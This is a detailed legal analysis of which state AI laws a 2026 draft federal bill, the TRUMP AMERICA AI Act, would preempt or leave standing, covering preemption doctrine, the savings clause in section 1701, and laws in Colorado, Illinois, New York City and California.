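# Which state AI laws the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft would override, and which it would leave standing

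## What is preemption, and why did Senator Blackburn draft a federal AI law?

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States law on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the 291-page text on 18 March 2026 as a discussion draft, a bill that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing it in Congress. In her office's press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she called for "one federal rulebook for AI" and blamed a patchwork of state laws for holding back innovation.

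The bill's name is an acronym, and the full title ends with the aim of "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry". The "chaos" is the variety of AI rules that states have written while Congress has passed no general AI law. In 2025 alone, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states enacted some. The bill would still allow some differences between states. Section 441 lets states give minors "greater protection" than the federal rules on online child safety would, and section 1701 preserves "generally applicable" law. A social media company could therefore still face different child-safety rules in different states after the bill became law. Whether that defeats the purpose of a single rulebook depends on how each part of the bill handles preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

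### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when state law conflicts with it. A federal statute does not automatically override every state law on the same subject. Courts ask how much state law Congress meant to displace. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into two types, express and implied.

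Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it is displacing state law. The wording matters because the Supreme Court has given some stock phrases fixed meanings. For instance, a clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is broader than one that displaces only laws "covering" it.

Implied preemption needs no such clause, since a court infers it from the federal law's structure and purpose. Sometimes the court concludes that Congress has taken over a whole field, as it has with nuclear safety, and left states no room to regulate it. More often the dispute is about conflict preemption, which has two forms. Impossibility preemption applies when a person cannot obey both the state and federal laws. Obstacle preemption applies when a person could obey both, but the state law would hinder what Congress was trying to achieve.

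Suppose a federal statute required chatbot companies to keep records of conversations for one year, and a state required companies to delete them after a month. No company could obey both, so the federal law would preempt the state law. If the state instead required companies to keep the records for two years, a company could comply with both laws by keeping them that long. A court might still strike down the state law if it found that Congress chose one year to balance investigating harm against protecting privacy. But if Congress meant one year only as a minimum, the state law would survive, even though the federal statute could specify the same period in both cases.

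Both forms are broader than their names suggest. As Adkins and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court has found compliance "impossible" even where a company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court blocked car safety claims under state common law, which judges develop case by case, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover those claims. A bill that expressly overrides little state law may therefore override more when courts interpret it.

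Courts sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption in some cases and ignored it in others. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly that applies. A state defending a child-safety law would invoke the presumption but could not count on a court applying it.

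Even when a federal law preempts a state law, companies have to keep obeying the state law until a court blocks it. According to Ropes & Gray, a company can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to enforce its law, or sue a state official beforehand, and another state or the federal government can also sue.

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

When Congress sets a standard, it has to decide whether states may demand more. The federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives an example of each. Federal health-privacy rules are a floor, so a clinic must follow both those rules and any stricter state ones. The statute that requires federal health warnings on cigarette packs acts as a ceiling, so a state cannot require a different warning on the pack.

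Debates about preemption are mostly about whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling. Supporters of broad preemption cite the cost of following many sets of rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that state governments are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whose injuries federal regulators failed to prevent. A floor gives businesses only part of what they want, because a company selling nationwide must still either track every stricter state law or apply the strictest rule everywhere. A ceiling removes that burden, but if Congress sets it too low, states cannot add the missing protections.

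Congress often uses a savings clause to identify state law that a federal statute leaves in force. Some clauses list kinds of state law that the statute does not preempt. Others provide that obeying the federal rule is no defense to a claim under state law, or keep existing legal remedies available. Duke University cautions that the effect depends greatly on the exact words. A savings clause can also make a federal standard a minimum that states may exceed. The second sentence of section 441 does this for the protection of minors, while the first displaces state law only where it "conflicts" with the federal rules.

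In a single bill, Congress can set a floor for children's safety, set a ceiling for another subject, and leave a third alone.

### The moratorium that failed

Blackburn's draft followed a 2025 fight over a much more sweeping proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans in Congress tried to put into President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed it so that only states that held back from regulating AI would receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The moratorium contained no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would have halted. Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

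Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would be hard to comply with. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, that he found it very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Others warned that differing laws would handicap American firms against Chinese ones. But a majority of Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did many state legislators and attorneys general of both parties.

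Blackburn at first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted Tennessee's ELVIS Act and state laws on child safety, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Critics objected that states could still have lost the power to enforce even the exempted laws if those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support, citing problems with the language, and joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. On the Senate floor she said it was frustrating that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes,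 and said of the states, "They're the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space."

The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of the proposed decade-long moratorium, but argues that the pressure to centralize authority has persisted. That seems right, but the matter was less settled than the margin suggests. Only hours earlier, the moratorium had looked like it might survive, and Cruz himself voted to delete it after his compromise had collapsed. The one senator to vote no, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the larger budget bill. Cantwell said the result allowed senators to work together on a new federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

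The Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but many senators still wanted national rules. Later in 2025, Congress declined to put a similar moratorium into the annual defense bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three objections to state regulation: fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models; and some regulate beyond the state's borders. Trump's example of bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he argued might force AI models to produce false results.

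The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when existing law on deceptive business practices might preempt state requirements.

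But an executive order is neither a statute nor a regulation authorized by Congress, and Ropes & Gray conclude that this one cannot preempt state law on its own. The federal government would have to persuade courts that existing federal law already displaced the state laws, which is an awkward argument when the President's own order calls for a national standard that does not yet exist. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only the Justice Department met its deadline under the order, setting up the task force on 9 January 2026. Six months after the order, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Congress had stalled while states pressed ahead with narrower bills on chatbots and children, AI in employment, and the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes.

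For the shape of a federal statute, the most important part of the order is section 8. It instructs two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the administration's policy. The recommendation was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on three named subjects:

- child safety
- computing and data center infrastructure for AI, apart from generally applicable reforms to permitting
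- state governments' own purchase and use of AI

Section 8 also allows exceptions for "other topics", which it does not name. The President's plan for a single national standard therefore had exceptions from the start. Child safety was on both his list and Cruz's. The three named subjects did not include protection of artists' voices, which the failed compromise would have exempted, or state safety laws for the most powerful AI models. Trump did write elsewhere in the order, however, that a national framework should respect copyright.

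### What Blackburn put forward

Blackburn had resisted limits on state AI laws when there was no federal law to replace them. By drafting one, she could support Trump's call for a national standard without giving up that position. Her press release contrasted federal "standards and protections" with "AI amnesty". On the day of the release, she told a Senate hearing that the President had asked her "to take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. A White House spokesperson did not directly address the proposal. Axios's *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) cited a source who said she had been working with the White House on the draft and expected further negotiation. Two days after the release, the administration sent Congress its own recommendations, the White House Framework.

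Her draft also departs from the spirit of Trump's order. He wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, but the draft would add a good deal of new regulation. It would let people sue AI developers over defective products, bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, and fine developers of advanced systems at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a federal evaluation program.

The March draft has 17 titles, many of them existing bills from senators of both parties. Blackburn included her own Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas (realistic computer-generated imitations of a person's voice or appearance). Other titles come from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on companion chatbots, AI-related layoffs and the testing of advanced systems; from Richard Durbin, an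 Illinois Democrat, on liability for harm caused by AI; and from Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, on ending Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Others cover copyright, political bias, data center costs and research funding. Blackburn had published an outline in December 2025, but without bill text. When the March draft appeared, she had not formally introduced it, no committee had received it, and most of the bills inside it had not yet gone through a committee drafting session in that Congress. She was still calling it a discussion draft on 27 April, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If enacted as written, most of it would take effect after 180 days, but some parts have their own timetables, including the Kids Online Safety provisions, which would generally take effect after 18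 months.

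## How does the draft decide which state AI laws fall?

Most state laws on biased or automated decision-making would probably survive Blackburn's draft, mainly because no title expressly preempts them and companies could obey both them and the federal rules. Section 1701, the savings clause for "generally applicable" law, may also protect them, but the draft doesn't define that phrase, so this depends on how courts read it.

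### The clauses, title by title

Only five of the first sixteen titles in Blackburn's draft include a clause on whether state law survives. Section 1701, in Title XVII, applies to the whole bill.

| Title | Section | Effect on state law | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Chatbot developers' duty of care | None | No clause | – |
| II. Reports on AI and jobs | None | No clause | – |
| III. Repeal of Section 230 | None | No clause | – |
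| IV. Online child safety | 441, 422(a) | Preempts and preserves | State law falls only if it "conflicts"; greater protection for minors and student-privacy laws stay |
| V. Chatbots and AI companions | 505(e) | Preserves | State law at least as protective of chatbot users |
| VI. Evaluation of advanced AI | None | No clause | – |
| VII. Liability for AI products | 734 | Preempts | Only where state law "conflicts" |
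| VIII. Audits for political bias | None | No clause | – |
| IX. Standards and research | None | No clause | – |
| X. Shared research computing | None | No clause | – |
| XI. Data center power costs | None | No clause | – |
| XII. Digital replicas | 1202(g) | Preempts and preserves | Claims over replicas in expressive works fall; older state laws and those on sexual or election replicas stay |
| XIII. Subpoenas for training records | None | No clause | – |
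| XIV. Labels on digital content | 1406(b)(6)(B) | Preserves | State officials' cases in state court under state law |
| XV. Copyright and AI training | None | No clause | – |
| XVI. Federal purchases of AI | None | No clause | – |
| XVII. Miscellaneous | 1701 | Preserves | "Generally applicable law" |

Title XII is the only title that displaces a class of state claims whether or not they conflict with federal law. Sections 441 and 734 displace state law only where it "conflicts" with the federal provisions, which the Supremacy Clause would do anyway. The word "only" would still make it hard for a company to argue that Congress had taken over the whole field of online child safety or of liability for AI products.

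Sections 505(e) and 1406(b)(6)(B) preserve state law and preempt none of it. Section 505(e) protects state chatbot rules that are at least as protective as Title V. It does not preempt weaker rules, so companies might have to follow those too. Section 1406(b)(6)(B) lets state officials keep bringing cases under state law, but it limits only the effect of the subsection on state enforcement. A company could still argue that another part of Title XIV preempts the state law at issue.

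Title III would give states more room to apply their own laws by repealing Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Section 230 currently preempts state-law claims that are inconsistent with it.

Under the other titles without a preemption clause, a state law stands unless a court finds implied preemption. Title II, for example, would require companies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many workers they had laid off because of AI. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. An employer can easily comply with both requirements, so Connecticut's rule should survive.

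Titles IV and VII of the bill preempt state laws that conflict with their provisions. Title XII preempts more broadly, while section 1701 could save a state law despite a conflict. Short summaries of the bill tend to miss these differences. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), for example, describes the bill only as preempting state laws that conflict with its provisions.

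### Section 1701, phrase by phrase

Section 1701 begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of this Act", so it takes precedence over the rest of the bill. If it protects a state law, that law stays in force even where section 441, 734 or 1202(g) would otherwise override it.

The protection also covers "the amendments made by this Act". Several titles amend older statutes, as Title XV does with the Copyright Act. But section 1701 does not undo preemption already in those statutes. The Copyright Act, for example, would continue to displace state-law rights equivalent to copyright, as it has long done.

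The central clause provides that nothing in the Act "shall preempt any generally applicable law". Blackburn did not limit this to express preemption or to the law of a "State", so on its face it also rules out implied preemption, and it can cover city ordinances.

Section 2 of the draft defines "artificial intelligence" but not "generally applicable law". Blackburn instead gives two examples. One is "a body of common law", such as the judge-made rules on negligence and fraud. The other is "a scheme of sectoral governance", which presumably means the regulation of one industry, such as insurance or medicine. A law can therefore be "generally applicable" without covering the whole economy. The term probably means a law that applies regardless of the technology a business uses.

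The sentence ends by including "a law, regulation, or other provision" with legal force "that may address artificial intelligence". Whether section 1701 protects laws written specifically for AI depends largely on these words.

### Are laws written for AI "generally applicable"?

On the broad reading, the final words add AI laws to the protected group. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, takes this view in Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, a news report for the privacy association IAPP. She said section 1701 "broadly preserves" state and local AI laws. She expected requirements on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency to survive, and told companies in Colorado, Illinois and New York to expect those rules to remain in force.

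Other law firms read the clause similarly, with different degrees of confidence. Fox Rothschild describes it as sparing "a body of common law or laws addressing artificial intelligence". That wording makes AI laws a separate example of what is protected, which is the point in dispute. It also omits the words "sectoral governance" and "may". Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) more cautiously concludes that the clause "may leave substantial room" for state laws on bias audits and transparency, and warns clients not to assume they can end their state compliance programs.

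On the narrow reading, the final words apply only to laws that are already generally applicable. They make clear that such a law does not lose its protection because one of its provisions deals with AI. A civil rights statute with a section on hiring algorithms would be protected, but a statute that regulates only AI would not.

Courts have used the phrase in this narrower sense before. The Federal Arbitration Act lets states apply general contract law, such as rules on fraud, to arbitration agreements, but the Supreme Court has held that this does not protect rules aimed at arbitration. In *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996), it struck down a Montana law that required contracts to announce an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on the first page. By the same logic, the clause in section 1701 would let a state apply its fraud law to an AI company, but would not help it defend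 a statute written for AI.

A House draft that Jung describes, the Great American AI Act, draws the same line. It would preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" the development of AI models while leaving laws "of general applicability" intact. Different legislators wrote that bill, so it doesn't establish what Blackburn meant, but it suggests how people drafting AI laws in 2026 understood the term.

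The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also fits the narrow reading better. It says the Act does not preempt "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence", so a law apparently has to be generally applicable and also deal with AI to be spared. A court would not treat a senator's summary as binding.

Title XII also suggests that section 1701 does not protect every state law that addresses AI. Title XII saves many state laws on digital replicas only if they existed before the Act. That cut-off date would achieve very little if section 1701 protected later replica laws too, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless. Title XII also refers to state statutes "specifically regulating" certain replicas. Blackburn could have used the same phrase in section 1701 to cover laws aimed at AI, but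 did not.

Supporters of the broad reading can answer that "notwithstanding" should be taken literally, so section 1701 prevails even if other clauses then have little effect. They can add that if Blackburn had wanted to protect only technology-neutral laws, she could have ended the sentence after "sectoral governance". A court that applied the presumption against preemption might resolve the doubt in favor of the states.

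The narrow reading seems better, but the drafting is poor enough that a court could adopt either reading. Blackburn could write "including a law that specifically regulates artificial intelligence" if she wants state AI statutes to survive, or exclude such laws just as briefly if she does not.

### What happens to a law that section 1701 does not protect?

Section 1701 only limits preemption, so a state law outside its protection is not automatically preempted. Nor does any other title expressly preempt state laws on hiring algorithms or automated decisions. A company could argue that by saving general laws, Congress implied that it wanted to preempt AI-specific ones. But Blackburn wrote express preemption into Titles IV, VII and XII, and a court would ask why she had not done the same for these laws.

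Leong's practical conclusion may therefore be right even if her reading of section 1701 is wrong. But on the narrow reading, implied preemption could still override a state AI law.

A court might find that Congress had taken over the whole field of AI regulation. Jung argues that the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would let federal agencies occupy the field and so preempt state AI laws by implication. The bill would make a federal center the main authority on AI standards. Title IX of Blackburn's draft has almost the same name as that bill and would establish the same center.

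The argument looks weak when applied to her draft. Under Title IX, the center helps develop "voluntary best practices", which give little reason to conclude that states may not regulate. Titles IV and V also invite states to go further than federal law, which is hard to reconcile with federal control of the whole field.

That leaves conflict preemption, through either impossibility or an obstacle to Congress's purpose.

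### The lesson of *Geier*

*Geier v. American Honda*, the car safety case, began when Alexis Geier crashed her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She sued Honda under District of Columbia common law, claiming the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal rules required manufacturers to fit only some of their 1987 cars with automatic protection, and let them choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts.

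The federal statute had a preemption clause and a savings clause, under which complying with a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court agreed that, because of the savings clause, the preemption clause did not cover Geier's claim. But it held, five to four, that the savings clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, partly to win public acceptance. A common-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan, so her claim failed.

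A savings clause therefore does not block conflict preemption by itself. But Section 1701 is considerably stronger than the clause in *Geier*, which only removed a defense that a company might raise against a lawsuit. Section 1701 provides that "nothing" in the Act shall preempt a protected law. The Court in *Geier* accepted that Congress could choose to tolerate real conflicts between state and federal law, but found no sign that Congress had done so. Section 1701 looks like such a sign for the laws it covers.

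Even so, a court might hesitate to read section 1701 literally. Title V would forbid chatbot companies to transfer the data they use to check users' ages to "any other entity". Suppose a state attorney general demanded those records under a general consumer protection law. The company could not obey both the demand and Title V, yet section 1701 would appear to leave the state law in force. Judges dislike concluding that Congress has left people with conflicting legal duties, and might look for a narrower reading of one of the provisions.

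*Geier* matters more directly for AI-specific laws outside section 1701. A company challenging such a law would look for a choice that Congress deliberately left open and the state took away.

Title XIV may provide one. It would require companies that sell AI tools for making content to let users choose whether to attach information showing that the content is synthetic. AI Law Tracker, a private compliance site, listed California's AI Transparency Act as due to apply from 2 August 2026. That act requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, whatever the user wants. A provider could satisfy both laws by always embedding the disclosure and offering the user an additional label. It might still argue that California had removed a choice that Congress gave to users, much as Geier's claim would have removed a choice from Honda.

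California would have a good answer in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules let manufacturers choose between two kinds of seat belt for some rear seats, but the Supreme Court still allowed a state-law claim that Mazda had chosen the wrong one. A federal option overrides state law only if preserving that choice was a significant objective of the rule, and in *Williamson* it was not. Nothing in Title XIV explains why users should decide, so California's law would probably survive. The provider's argument would be stronger if Congress later explained that it wanted to protect users who had reasons to leave content unlabeled.

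The conflict in *Geier* came from an agency's regulation, so readers cannot identify every conflict from the draft's text alone. Title I would tell the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on "minimum reasonable safeguards" for chatbots, but it has no clause on state law. The word "minimum" suggests that states could require more. A court would still have to compare the Commission's final rules with the requirements in Colorado's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act.

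### Title VIII's audits for political bias

Title VIII is the part of the draft closest to state laws on AI bias, but it covers a different kind of bias. Section 801 would require each provider of a "high-risk" AI system to get an independent audit every year to detect "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider would then have 180 days to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission. A system is high-risk if companies use it in a setting that creates a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security, and the Commission would decide which systems qualify. Blackburn lists employment and education among the areas of concern, so hiring tools could well be included.

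Senator Blackburn's office presents the title containing Section 801 as a response to bias against "conservative figures" in its section-by-section summary. State laws on AI in hiring mainly address race, sex and other traits protected by civil rights law. Section 801 does not require the federal audits to cover race or sex, though Barnes & Thornburg at one point describe them as covering "bias and viewpoint discrimination", which could suggest that they do.

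Section 801 also requires less than the name "Bias Mitigation and Equity" implies. A company would have to look for political bias and report what its auditor found, but the title sets no passing standard and does not require the company to fix the system. Blackburn's office describes the audits as a way to "prevent" discrimination, and publicity might have that effect.

This makes a clash with state law less likely, and Blackburn removed one possible clash over privacy. Companies would have to give auditors access to all relevant information, which might include personal data that state law protects. But section 801 does not require a disclosure that would create a significant risk of violating state law, so a company could withhold data that a state's privacy law barred it from disclosing.

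Suppose a state barred employers from asking applicants about their politics, and an auditor wanted to know whether a hiring tool rejected Republicans more often than Democrats. The ban would make the audit harder, but the auditor could submit invented résumés that differed only in their political content. The company could still obey both the state law and the federal draft.

### Colorado's law, before and after its rewrite

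Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Trump singled out in his executive order, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. It never took effect. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. According to Jung, the Justice Department intervened against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely.

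Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. On 14 May, before the old act's starting date of 30 June, Governor Jared Polis signed their replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) point out.

Colorado's replacement law regulates technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) lists its main elements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate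 personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many of the industries likely to use the technology are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Ordinary discrimination claims still matter. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the law voids contract terms that would make one company cover the cost of another's discriminatory use of the technology.

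It is not completely certain that companies will have to comply on 1 January. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law. In October Mills described enforcement as still suspended, although xAI had brought the suit against the old act. Meanwhile, the state published interim draft rules on 6 October and set a hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the draft kept the January date and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The state had offered only to focus its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Technology and banking groups also objected to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. This pressure for more time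 suggests that businesses did not expect the lawsuit to free them from the deadline.

Under Blackburn's draft, Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, would face no express preemption. On the broad reading of section 1701, it would also be safe from implied preemption. On the narrow reading, Colorado could argue that SB 26-189 is part of a generally applicable law, because it belongs to the state's consumer protection statute, as Lowenstein Sandler explain. But a court would be more likely to look at what SB 26-189 itself regulates, which is only automated decision-making technology, since otherwise a legislature could protect any AI law by placing it in a general code.

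Colorado's law would probably survive even without section 1701's protection. A lender could give a Colorado customer a human review and have its system audited for political bias in the same year without either task interfering with the other. Nothing in Title VIII suggests that Congress would want to stop states from giving people a right to explanations or corrections.

Colorado's 2024 act would have been more exposed to preemption. Title XVI of the draft would bar federal agencies from buying language models that developers had manipulated in favor of "diversity, equity, and inclusion". A developer might have argued that Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination pushed developers toward that kind of adjustment. But Title XVI sets conditions only on federal purchases, which would have seriously weakened the argument. Colorado has since repealed the duty, though the Trump administration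 was still citing the old ban on algorithmic discrimination in a July 2026 proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Illinois and New York City

Illinois's law on AI in employment, HB 3773, has a better claim to protection under section 1701. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It bars employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against people on protected grounds, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those grounds. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

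Illinois's HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination whether or not an employer uses software. Section 1701 covers a "provision" that may address AI, and HB 3773 fits that description well because it added AI provisions to a general civil rights law. Even a court that adopted the narrow reading might protect the Illinois law.

A stricter court could examine Illinois's AI provisions separately and decide that they were not generally applicable, but the state would still lose little. The provisions would fall only if they conflicted with the draft, and an employer can comply with both by notifying applicants about AI and avoiding racial discrimination while its software provider arranges a political audit. Even if the provisions fell, the Human Rights Act's general ban on employment discrimination would still apply to an employer that used AI.

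New York City's bias-audit rule, Local Law 144, is a harder case for section 1701. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city has enforced the rule since July 2023. Leong included New York's requirements among those that companies should expect to keep following.

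Unlike Illinois's provisions, Local Law 144 is a standalone law covering one kind of software. On the narrow reading, it is not generally applicable, so the city would have to show that it did not conflict with Title VIII.

It could probably do so. The city's duty falls on the employer that uses the tool, whereas Title VIII would apply to the tool's "provider", which the draft does not define. If a court treated a single company as both, it would need one audit for race and sex bias and another for political bias, and one auditor might be able to do both. A company could argue under *Geier* that Congress had deliberately chosen to require audits for political bias alone. But after *Williamson*, a court would want some sign that sparing companies from other audits was one of the draft's aims, and the draft contains no such sign.

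Reducing a disparity found in one audit could still create a disparity in the other. Race and party allegiance are correlated in the United States, so an employer that adjusted its tool to select candidates more evenly by race might change how often it selected Democrats or Republicans, and the political audit could then report that disparity. This would not be a legal conflict, because neither Local Law 144 nor Title VIII requires a company to change its tool in response to an audit.

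## What could states still do to protect children?

Blackburn's draft would let states keep most of their child-safety laws and pass stricter ones, both for social media and similar services (Title IV) and for chatbots (Title V). States could not, however, be more lenient than Congress. This matters most for AI companions, because the draft would bar minors from using them, while California allows it with safeguards.

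### Title IV: social media, games and messaging

Title IV contains the Kids Online Safety Act, which would apply to social networks, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. Schools, libraries, nonprofits and email services would be exempt. The title defines a "child" as anyone under 13 and a "minor" as anyone under 17. It probably doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT, because an "online platform" must be mainly a community forum for user-created content.

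Section 412's duty of care would require platforms to design features that keep minors online with reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Platforms would not have to stop a teenager from deliberately searching for something.

Section 413 sets more specific rules for platforms that know a user is a minor. They must limit features such as infinite scroll and autoplay by default, offer an opt-out from personalized recommendations, and restrict sharing of the user's location. They must also default to their most protective settings unless a parent changes them. Parents could view a teenager's settings and control those of a child under 13. Section 414 requires notices to families, and section 415 requires platforms with more than 10 million monthly US users to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

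A platform "knows" a user's age if it has actual knowledge or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knows, so it could not ignore obvious signs of a user's age. But the Kids Online Safety provisions do not require it to check anyone's age.

Section 441 preempts a state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with Title IV, so a court would strike down the conflicting part and leave the rest. The section's second sentence lets states give "greater protection to minors". The definition of a minor as someone under 17 applies only to an earlier part of the title, so a state could probably protect 17-year-olds too under section 441.

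The sentence in Blackburn's framework that preserves state laws giving minors greater protection covers only "this title", and Title V has a different test for preemption. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted that sentence but overstated its scope when it reported that nothing in the framework would preempt such laws.

### Title V: chatbots and AI companions

Title V is Hawley's GUARD Act. It would apply to anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States, whatever the company's size, and would treat everyone under 18 as a minor. A 17-year-old would count as a minor when using a chatbot but not when using social media.

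Every chatbot user would need an account. On the day the title took effect, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the owners proved their age with government identification or another reliable method. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. They could not pose as therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals.

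Companies would have to keep minors from using AI companions, though minors could still use ordinary chatbots. Section 501 defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The definition clearly covers an app that offers a virtual girlfriend, but it's less clear whether it covers a general assistant designed to have a warm manner.

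Title V would also create new crimes. A company could face a fine of up to $100,000 per offense for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or might draw minors into sexually explicit conduct.

The "at least as protective" test in section 505(e) is easier to meet in one respect than the second sentence of section 441, because a state law only has to match the federal rules. But the comparison also includes any regulations that the US Attorney General issues under the title. If those regulations became stricter, a state law might lose its protection.

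### When is a state law stronger, and when does it conflict?

California's AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is a good example of a stronger law. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), social media companies will have to stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16, or keep those users off their platforms.

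Suppose a 14-year-old in Fresno opens an account. Under section 413, the platform would limit infinite scroll by default, and a parent could lift the limit. AB 1709 would bar the platform from offering her the feature at all. The platform could obey both laws by leaving infinite scroll off for her.

The platform might still borrow Honda's argument from *Geier* and say that California had taken away a choice Congress deliberately left to parents. But unlike the statute in *Geier*, section 441 invites states to set stricter rules. Compulsive use is one of the harms Title IV is meant to prevent, so removing a feature that encourages it looks like "greater protection", and AB 1709 would very likely survive.

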